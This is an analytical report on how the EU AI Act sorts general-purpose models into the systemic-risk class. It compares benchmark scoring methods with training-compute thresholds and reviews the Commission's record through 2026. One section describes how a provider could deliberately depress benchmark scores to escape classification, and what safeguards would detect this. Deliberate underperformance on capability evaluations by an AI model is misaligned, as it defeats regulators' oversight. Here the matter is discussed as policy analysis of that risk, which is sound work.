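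Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is clearly robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a classification depends on the order of models around the cut-off, which tau does not measure separately. Even the smallest amount of noise typically moves a model's total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. If both models' scores contain that much noise, Mistral Large scores higher than GPT-4o about four times in ten.

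The choice of benchmarks matters just as much here. Without HumanEval, and with the other coefficients unchanged, Mistral Large would have a slightly higher total than GPT-4o, though recalculating the weights would shift both totals a little. The authors suspected that HumanEval was saturated, so a regulator following their advice might well have dropped it and reached the opposite result for Mistral Large.

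The authors consider their noise levels large, but differences of this size occur in practice. Epoch AI recorded 49% on GPQA-diamond for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the authors' table lists 43.9% without specifying which version they tested. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists 50.3% for the May 2024 version and 53.8% for the November version.

These differences could change a model's classification if a provider and the regulator used different test procedures. Vals AI measured 47.7% for Mistral Large. If that figure replaced the paper's 41.9%, the model would score about 1.13 and pass the cut-off easily. But if GPT-4o's result also came from Vals AI, the cut-off would rise to at least 1.20, and Mistral Large would miss it again. The reference model's score is therefore useful as a cut-off only if the same tester measures both models in the same way.

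### Errors in the table

The method can only be as good as the scores in the table, and several are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, came 31st out of 33 because, the authors explain, it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 79.8% for the same model on a demanding mathematics competition, while the table gives it 26.5% in mathematics.

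QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, may have had the same problem. It solved 80.5% of the programming tasks but scored below 3% on each of the other benchmarks.

The entries for Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, look implausible too. The version with 7 billion parameters apparently scored 73.3% in mathematics, slightly above OpenAI's far more advanced o1-preview. The version with 13 billion parameters scored zero on three of the four benchmarks. Both versions have the same score on GPQA-diamond. The authors filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, which may explain some of these figures, but they don't mark which figures are estimates.

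Errors like these affect every model's score, because the averages, spreads and weights all come from the full table. A wrong entry for Llama 2, for example, slightly changes the scores of all the other models. The authors were open about the quality of their data and said that a real application would need much more rigour. Their formula is therefore an illustration that a regulator could not adopt as it is.

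The failure of DeepSeek-R1 also shows that the test procedure should have set a minimum for the number of tokens a model is allowed to use. For the four question-based benchmarks, the procedure specifies step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples in the prompt, a fixed level of randomness, and the number of runs, which is one for MMLU-Pro and three for the others. It doesn't specify how many tokens the model must be allowed. With the limit used for the table, DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and would have failed at the first stage.

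### An ageing basket

The study used data collected by February 2025 and appeared in October. By then, according to the study, HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing between the leading models. OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 in the study's test.

The best scores are even higher in 2026, but the paper's saturation rule is so strict that two of its main benchmarks still don't count as saturated. The top three models on Vals AI's GPQA-diamond leaderboard of September 2026 scored 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. None of these results is within one point of 100%. The best MMLU-Pro score is even further from 100%, at 89.8% according to Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro*. Yet Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-diamond on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated, and Artificial Analysis has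 retired both benchmarks from its main index.

The rule allows the regulator to lower the ceiling if some questions have a wrong answer or no answer. On Vals AI's figures, nine faulty questions would lower the ceiling to 95.5% and bring all three leading models within one percentage point of it. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that fewer than nine are faulty. In any case, a rule that depends on so few questions is a poor guide to whether a benchmark is still useful.

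A better question is whether the benchmark can separate models near the cut-off. GPQA-diamond could still do this if the cut-off were GPT-4o's score, since scores around 50% leave plenty of room above and below. But GPT-4o is no longer among the most advanced models. Its November 2024 version ranks 119th of the 138 entries on Vals AI's list. Near the top, 26 entries score between 90% and 95.5%. Epoch AI calculated a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5 on this benchmark, so many of those 26 are too close to tell apart.

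Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated such problems and recommend that the regulator replace saturated benchmarks, raise the cut-off and revise the instructions for running the tests every six months. Even six months may be too long for some benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that some tests designed to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months.

An update would also change what a score means, because new benchmarks and new models change the averages and weights. A score of 0.99 in one edition would not represent the same capability as 0.99 in the next. The regulator would have to retest the reference model each time, and a provider could not be sure how its model would fare under the next edition.

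The authors accept that some models will lose their high-impact status when the cut-off rises, although Article 52 provides no clear procedure for this.

### Who chooses the reference model?

The authors leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, "based on legal, policy and risk considerations". Of all the decisions in the method, this one has the greatest effect on who owes the extra duties:

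| Reference model | Score | Models at or above it, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 |

Principal component analysis can rank the models, but it cannot show how many of them are "the most advanced". For updates, the paper recommends setting the threshold between the least capable model in the most advanced group and the most capable model outside it. To do that, the regulator must already know which models belong to the group.

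The decision is political because it determines which companies bear the costs. With GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off falls between an American model and a European one. The paper calls the choice arbitrary, and there is no sign that it was meant to spare Mistral. But a regulator that drew the same line would have to explain why such a small difference should determine whether a European company has to meet the extra duties.

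A regulator could reduce such disputes by placing the cut-off in a wide gap between scores. In the paper's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, has 1.34. A cut-off between them would be much less sensitive to a few test questions than one just above Mistral Large. But some editions may not have a wide gap, and the gap's position would have no particular connection with risk.

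The authors thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. More than 80 entries on Vals AI's September 2026 list score higher than both on GPQA-diamond. GPQA-diamond is only one of the benchmarks, and the list counts some models more than once, but these scores show how quickly a fixed reference would bring ordinary models into the class.

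### Discouraging deliberately low scores

If the Commission published the benchmarks, the test procedure and the reference model, providers could calculate their own scores and find out whether their models have high-impact capabilities without waiting for its decision. They would also know exactly which scores lead to classification and could try to avoid them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

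- Providers may not train a model on the test questions, whether to raise its score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- The regulator prescribes the test conditions in detail and could supply the software for running the tests.
- Agents get at least a command line, a Python tool and a tool for editing code, so that a provider cannot lower the score by withholding them.
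- If the regulator gets a much better result with the method that the provider says it used, the regulator's result counts.

They also count on providers' concern for their reputation.

Combining several scores also offers some protection against a provider deliberately lowering one of them. o3-mini is the highest-scoring model in the table. To bring it below the cut-off by lowering only its GPQA-diamond result, OpenAI would have had to reduce that result from 66% to about 1.5%, which nobody would believe.

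The three-stage screen weakens this protection, because a model can leave the procedure by failing a single test. To get o3-mini out, OpenAI would only have needed to reduce its MMLU-Pro result from 79% to just under 65%. The regulator could limit this risk by checking models that narrowly fail the first stage, or whose other published results are unexpectedly good. This would cost more than the screen alone, but far less than running every benchmark on every model.

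### Adding safety tests

General capability is an imperfect guide to danger, so Vanschoren, who also worked on the benchmark proposal, suggests a "dual trigger" in a companion study for the Joint Research Centre. This trigger would supplement the measure of capability with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms.

The inexpensive capability tests, along with short tests for manipulation and loss of control, would apply to every general-purpose model. Models above the capability threshold or meant for high-risk fields would also face more expensive tests covering cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

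Vanschoren acknowledges that the tools for this are at an early stage. Cybersecurity benchmarks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are not. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover only narrow topics or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

The proposal also fits Article 51(1)(a) poorly, because that provision concerns only capabilities. Vanschoren wants classification to depend on a "combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, but does not specify whether a model needs both. If it does, a highly capable model without harmful tendencies would avoid the extra duties, which the Commission's guidelines rule out. If either is enough, a less capable model with harmful tendencies would be classified as having systemic risk, although the Act defines that risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could more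 easily consider evaluations of harmful tendencies when it designates a model under Annex XIII, whose criteria already include evaluations.

Many safety benchmarks also measure a model's safeguards, which the Commission disregards when it classifies models. AI Luminate, one of Vanschoren's examples, checks whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal content, so a provider can improve the result by training the model to refuse. Tests of what a model could do without its safeguards, such as whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, would suit Article 51 better.

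### Rating models by the difficulty of tasks

Zhou and colleagues object that the results of methods like principal component analysis depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers include. Their alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates the questions before rating the models.

The researchers defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on these scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's ratings. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get level 4 for understanding what other people believe and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

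A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. A model with ability 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however good it is at everything else. Adding another model to the study doesn't change these ability levels, but in the method of Hobbhahn and colleagues it can change every score. The researchers tested ADeLe on 15 language models and found that it predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the other methods they tried.

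Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, applied ADeLe to a different question under the Act: whether a model is general-purpose at all. They reject simple averages of benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a model can guess correctly. Hobbhahn and colleagues, in the same collection, recommend the quite different method of standardising the columns, which adjusts for some of these differences but does not show how hard the questions are.

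Choosing a cut-off is still a problem with ADeLe. Averaged over the abilities Burden and colleagues considered most relevant, GPT-4o scored 3.90 and o1 scored 5.33. The researchers thought a threshold of about 4.0 would match what people intuitively regard as a general-purpose model, and gave GPT-4o as an example of one that qualifies. But by their figures GPT-4o would just miss that threshold, while a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would pass with 4.13. To apply ADeLe to Article 51, the Commission would still have to choose a reference model, though that model's rating would not change whenever a competitor released a new model.

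The scales have no upper limit, so in principle they never saturate, but someone has to keep writing harder questions and establish how hard they are. Burden and colleagues suggest linking each level to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 a question at level 5. They concede that nobody could recruit enough people to check the highest levels directly, so they propose estimating them from easier questions and expert judgement. OpenAI's o1 had already passed level 5 in their study, so ratings of the most advanced models would depend largely on such estimates.

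## Why did training compute become the test used in practice?

The Commission has not adopted any of these methods for Article 51(1)(a), so providers classify their models by adding up training compute. In 2023, the negotiators treated compute as a stopgap. Researchers have since made a fuller case for using compute, and some of their arguments would still apply if good capability tests existed.

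### The reasons given in 2023

Compute was originally chosen because nothing better was available. In October 2023, the Spanish presidency told ambassadors that tools for measuring capability did not yet exist. Recital 111 of the final Act describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It treats the threshold as an initial one that benchmarks and indicators should supplement. The recital also notes that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market, which is too late for duties that start during development.

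Commission officials gave journalists much the same explanation on 11 December 2023, three days after the political deal. According to TechCrunch, they called 10^25 FLOP an initial threshold that could go up or down, and expected the AI Office to develop other benchmarks to use alongside it. The figure was meant to capture roughly the frontier models of the time. The officials said negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini exceeded it, and declined to say whether either model did. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that the officials left this assessment to the companies, which they considered best placed to make it.

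Outsiders expected a very small class. Verdict reported that month that, according to experts, only GPT-4 met the threshold.

ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a response to Parliament's 2023 position, already made some of the later arguments for compute. It recommended compute because it helps predict capabilities and because regulators can measure, verify and trace it. ORCG also wanted regulators to update the threshold and consider complementary metrics.

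### The case researchers made later

The most detailed arguments appeared after the deal. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concluded that compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Joint Research Centre with the same main title, worked out how a regulator could count compute and check the result. Heim co-wrote both studies, so they are not independent.

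One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it while planning the training run, before there is a model to benchmark. Erben and colleagues list six moments when a developer learns more about the eventual total, starting with the planning of data centres 3 to 12 months before training. They think the best time for notification is when the developer commits its hardware, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then the developer has settled the model's design and can estimate the total with high confidence, but has not yet spent most of the money.

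Compute is also a single number that anyone with the right data can calculate, in either of two ways. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves, typically 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and passes the Act's threshold in about 18 days.

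The other method needs no information about hardware:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For 23 models with enough published data, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size is tolerable for a threshold meant to separate orders of magnitude, but it could change how a model near the threshold is classified.

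Calculating the total requires judgment as well as formulas, because someone must decide which operations count. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11, so including the search makes the total hundreds of times larger. The researchers would include it, because the program generated the moves for its own training. They would exclude the operations used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whereas recital 111 includes synthetic data generation without making that distinction.

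Developers already track compute because it is one of their largest expenses. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute "for now" because providers must track it anyway, for instance to calculate their energy consumption. The paper describes benchmarks as too unsettled to rely on fully, since they saturate, fall out of use and lack standard procedures, but it still calls for a capability-based alternative to the compute thresholds.

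A Commission spokesperson also cited convenience, telling The Stack in July 2025 that companies should find a compute criterion fairly easy to assess. The remark concerned the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but a provider needs the same calculation for Article 51's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Compute is harder to manipulate than a test score. A provider can lower a score by using a plain prompt, but cutting compute usually produces a weaker model. The provider could still misreport how much compute it used. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the results of both methods, seek data from the cloud companies that rent out chips, protect whistleblowers and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

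These checks would expose large lies more reliably than small ones. The two methods can differ by a factor of two even when a provider is honest, so comparing them would not catch one that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a provider can divide its training between several cloud companies or belong to the same corporate group as a cloud company. Looking for models that perform suspiciously well also requires benchmarks, so the regulator would need some capability testing even to check the compute figures.

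Finally, regulators can apply a compute threshold without first agreeing on what capability is. Cravath (2026) argues that rules covering only some models need clear criteria, because a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. But someone still has to choose the threshold. Erben and colleagues discuss Hooker's 2024 objection that neither 10^25 FLOP nor the 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order has a clear scientific justification. They reply that regulators can set the threshold to cover a chosen number of leading models. This is workable, but regulators must still decide how many models count as "the most advanced".

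### What a presumption changes

To impose a duty, an authority must normally establish the facts that give rise to it. The presumption in Article 51(2) lets it establish a simpler fact instead, the amount of compute used to train the model. If that amount exceeds the threshold, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must show why that should be doubted.

The system can therefore operate even though nobody has defined the evaluation in Article 51(1)(a). Without any testing, the Commission can treat a model above the threshold as belonging to the class, and the provider knows that the duties apply. Measured capability affects the outcome only if a provider contests the presumption or the Commission considers designating a model.

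The presumption also determines who bears the risk of an inconclusive test, so classification depends more on compute when the tests are weaker. Suppose the available benchmarks cannot show whether a model matches the most advanced models. If its provider used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, the model stays in the class because the provider cannot rebut the presumption. If the provider used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same results will in practice leave the model outside the class.

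Providers have little reason to contest the presumption. They must comply while the Commission considers their arguments, and they would have to argue that an expensive new model is not among the best. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider that notifies the Commission before training could at least compare its planned design with existing models.

### Does more compute make a model more capable?

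During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its prediction error falls steadily as developers use more compute, as Erben and colleagues illustrate with 231 language models. Each further improvement requires multiplying the compute, so researchers compare performance with the logarithm of compute, which rises by one whenever compute grows tenfold.

Benchmark scores also improve with training compute across Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI puts the training compute of three sizes of Llama 3 at 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Hobbhahn and colleagues list combined scores of −1.80, −0.02 and 0.52 for the Llama 3.1 models of those sizes. The sixfold increase in compute from the middle model to the largest raises the score much less than the ninefold increase from the smallest to the middle one.

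Compute and performance are less closely related when comparing models from different developers. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and average performance over many tasks as weak, and they do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on individual tasks.

When a developer does not disclose enough information, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the model was below the EU threshold but performed like one above it.

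### Models on the wrong side of the line

The clearest mismatch between training compute and score is between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama. According to DeepSeek, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues gave it a score of only 0.52, compared with 1.83 for DeepSeek-V3.

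The reference model, GPT-4o, scored 0.99. If regulators used that score as the cut-off, the evaluation route would include DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B. The compute presumption gives the opposite result.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | No estimate | Probably not | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 |
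| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25, inferred from benchmarks | Probably | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 |

The scores come from a table presented as a mock example, but Llama's deficit to DeepSeek-V3 is fairly certain, since DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on all four benchmarks. Llama's deficit to GPT-4o is less certain because more than half of it comes from GPQA-diamond, a science benchmark on which testers have reported scores several percentage points apart for the same model.

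The compute figures vary in quality too. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores, so that figure cannot be used to test whether compute predicts scores. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B were not inferred this way, and among these three, the models trained with more compute scored lower. Three models chosen because their scores don't match their compute cannot refute a general trend, but a legal classification has to be right about individual models.

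OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini, which came first and third of the 33 models, may be two more such cases. Epoch AI thinks they were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because they are small. Together with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, they make up four of the nine models that reached GPT-4o's score. A benchmark test with that score as its cut-off would have classified all four, while the compute presumption would probably have classified none of them.

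### Why compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms are one cause because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts" design that uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion.

Better training data has a similar effect. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a mathematics benchmark after additional training on high-quality synthetic data. The additional training used only about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across fields than large ones, so a gain on one benchmark does not mean a small model matches the most advanced models.

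A distilled model gets much of its ability from the computation that went into the larger model it imitates. A regulator could in principle count some of that computation toward the small model's total, but this soon becomes difficult. A developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best, or use closed models whose compute is secret. One well-known training dataset draws on 17 different models.

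Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, can also improve reasoning with comparatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used only about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B as to pre-train it. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and used about 20% of R1's total compute on training after pre-training. Erben and colleagues think this later training improved R1's reasoning far more than the amount of compute would suggest, but they caution that R1 is a single case.

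A model may also perform better by doing more computation when someone uses it, for example by reasoning at length or producing several answers and choosing the best. None of this adds to its training compute. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of a threshold for developers because it happens downstream, after training. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because the extra computation during use distorts the comparison.

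Developers can also use a lot of compute without getting a correspondingly better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had found through experiments. Erben and colleagues propose counting rules that would exclude the compute for such experiments from a model's total, because it does not directly train the final model.

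Critics of the threshold cite several of these causes. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects compute to soon become a poor proxy for risk. It also objects that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on one technical approach.

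The Commission accepts much of the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that a large number of models probably exceed the threshold, while DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between training compute and capabilities has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They would lose confidence in it if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones with little extra compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models spread.

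### How many models are above the threshold?

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, counted eight models from seven developers that had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Epoch AI's most recent itemised count, from mid-2025, has 33, and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out.

The increase from eight to 33 overstates how many new models appeared that year. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already available in August 2024 but were missing from the earlier count. Epoch AI added them later, using benchmarks to estimate their training compute. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders often do not. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and it rates ten as speculative.

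On the other hand, 33 is well below the number to expect by December 2026. The list predates GPT-5 and everything released since, and because the threshold is fixed, no model ever drops off the list. It also treats models that share a pre-training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would count once, though the Commission might count them separately.

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark reasoned that few companies had spent $100 million on a training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, which was enough to exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's list supports the prediction to some extent, as it covers 12 developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco, though they may not all offer their models in the EU.

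The best-resourced developers now train models with far more compute than the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model at the threshold uses about 2% as much. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, the ratio of frontier training compute to a fixed threshold will increase tenfold about every 17 months.

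The presumption covers both Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, which was trained with 46 times as much. This range is hard to reconcile with a class defined by the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* avoids this problem by calling a model "frontier" only if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for finding the top 10 to 20 models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

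A higher threshold would not solve the problem for long. In Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered very few models in mid-2025. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and more than 200 by 2030.

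Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the class. It should rise with the compute of the most advanced models if the aim is to track them, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms bring that ability to models with less compute. The relative definition in Article 3(64) supports a rising threshold. Erben and colleagues also prefer one, and would rely mainly on other regulatory tools for abilities that have spread to smaller models. Lowering the threshold would bring many old models back into the class, and the regulator might not have enough staff to assess them.

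### Is compute only a first filter?

Defenders of compute can accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler recommend it for choosing which models to examine, a more modest task than measuring capability. A first filter has to be available early and easy to apply. It can include some weak models if closer testing later rules them out, and it can miss some strong ones if there is another way to find them. Erben and colleagues answer the objection about small, capable models by pointing out that the Commission can designate them under Article 51(1)(b).

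Article 51 only partly fits this description. In a true two-stage system, a model above the threshold would undergo a capability test, and the extra duties would depend on the result. Under the Act, the duties apply first, and a capability assessment follows only if the provider contests the presumption. Good results in the safety tests under Article 55 do not remove the model from the class. Compute therefore decides the classification of a model that, like Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with a great deal of compute but has modest scores, unless the provider can persuade the Commission otherwise.

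The filter also needs a stronger way to find the models it misses. Designation is optional, and somebody must first notice that the model is unusually capable. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be on the market for months without the extra duties, even if its performance was well known in the field.

The description fits the Commission's own work better. The Commission learns from notifications which models use the most compute, often before training begins, and can then decide which of them to examine with its enforcement powers.

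## Has any model been classified on the strength of an evaluation?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has used a capability evaluation to classify a model as having systemic risk. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published the list of such models that Article 52 requires, or to have designated any model under Annex XIII. As far as the public record shows, every model now in this class qualified because of its training compute.

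### What the Commission has made public

The Act sets no deadline for the list, and it lets the European Commission leave out confidential business information. The Commission might use this exception when a provider notifies it before training begins, because naming the model would then reveal an unannounced product. The exception could justify leaving out individual models, but hardly the whole list.

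In late July 2026, just before enforcement began, the European Commission issued a press release on the rules for the most advanced models. The press release covered the scientific panel, a new scientific adviser and three channels for complaints and tips, but it did not name any model with systemic risk or mention a list or a designation.

The AI Office must nevertheless have its own working list of models with systemic risk. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office needed such a list to know whom to ask, and the notifications it receives are based on compute.

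Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct that list from product announcements. The European Commission counts every version from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a product with a new name may legally be an old model. Determining whether it is may require technical details that are not public. If the underlying model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider may have until August 2027 to comply, even for a version released today.

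*ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, along with Reddit and Roblox, under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. This decision is separate from classification under Article 51. The Digital Services Act covers online services with very large numbers of users, so the designation is not evidence of how capable the models behind ChatGPT are.

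An evaluation could also have removed a model from the systemic-risk class without public knowledge, since a provider above the compute threshold can present low test scores when it notifies the European Commission. No such decision is publicly known. The Commission has made this procedure more flexible than the wording of Article 52 suggests, because it may consider information sent after the notification and may set conditions for a later reassessment in its decision. A provider that could only forecast its scores before training can therefore submit real results once the model exists.

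### How the Commission reads the evaluation route

The Commission's 2025 guidelines left open whether the provider of a highly capable model below the compute threshold might already owe the extra duties. The Commission largely settled this in its later answers to frequently asked questions, where it says that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to comply with the safety and security obligations, unless it has designated their models. Elsewhere the Commission calls the first route to classification the "compute threshold condition", although Article 51(1)(a) does not mention compute.

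A court could still disagree with the Commission, but only the Commission can enforce these rules. A provider that follows the Commission's answers therefore faces little risk from the evaluation route until the Commission changes its position.

Measured capabilities can still matter for designation. In its answer on AI agents, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it designates models under criterion (e) of Annex XIII. The Commission seems to prefer using capability evidence in designations, where it weighs the evidence itself, case by case. Under Article 51(1)(a), providers would need a published standard to measure their own models against.

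### Requests to revise the test

The Commission has had several opportunities to set such a standard. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked it to update the threshold, reference criteria and indicators for classifying models with systemic risk before providers' duties began on 2 August of that year. The request is described in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. It covered the criteria and indicators that an evaluation would use, as well as the compute threshold. It was part of a wider appeal for simpler EU rules and more support for European AI start-ups.

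The duties took effect on schedule, and the test had not changed. The Commission then planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which could have rewritten Article 51, but the final regulation left the article unchanged. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the need for amendments mainly to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The Commission can raise the threshold or add benchmarks by delegated act, without new legislation, so leaving Article 51 alone does not show that lawmakers were satisfied with the test. In August 2026, after the amendment, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed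 the threshold among the parts of the Act the Commission can adapt.

By then the Commission had set its priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that the internal document postponed both the criteria for designating models and a method for estimating energy consumption. According to LexisNexis's summary, the top priority was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the postponed items might still follow in 2026. MLex's *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* describes a single act that would cover matters such as investigations.

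The document does not show that the Commission had decided against benchmarks. "Criteria for designating" most naturally refers to Annex XIII. Benchmarks for the evaluation route instead fall under the same power as the compute threshold, and the priorities included a review of that threshold. Still, the Commission put rules on how to investigate providers ahead of rules on which capabilities bring a model into the class. That order is defensible because the Commission needed procedures by August 2026 and could already use the compute presumption to identify which providers to supervise.

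On 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The article describes a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. Each revision makes it harder for a company planning a training run months ahead to know which threshold will apply when the run ends.

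There is no public sign that the Commission has since adopted a delegated act on either the threshold or the benchmarks.

### The scientific panel

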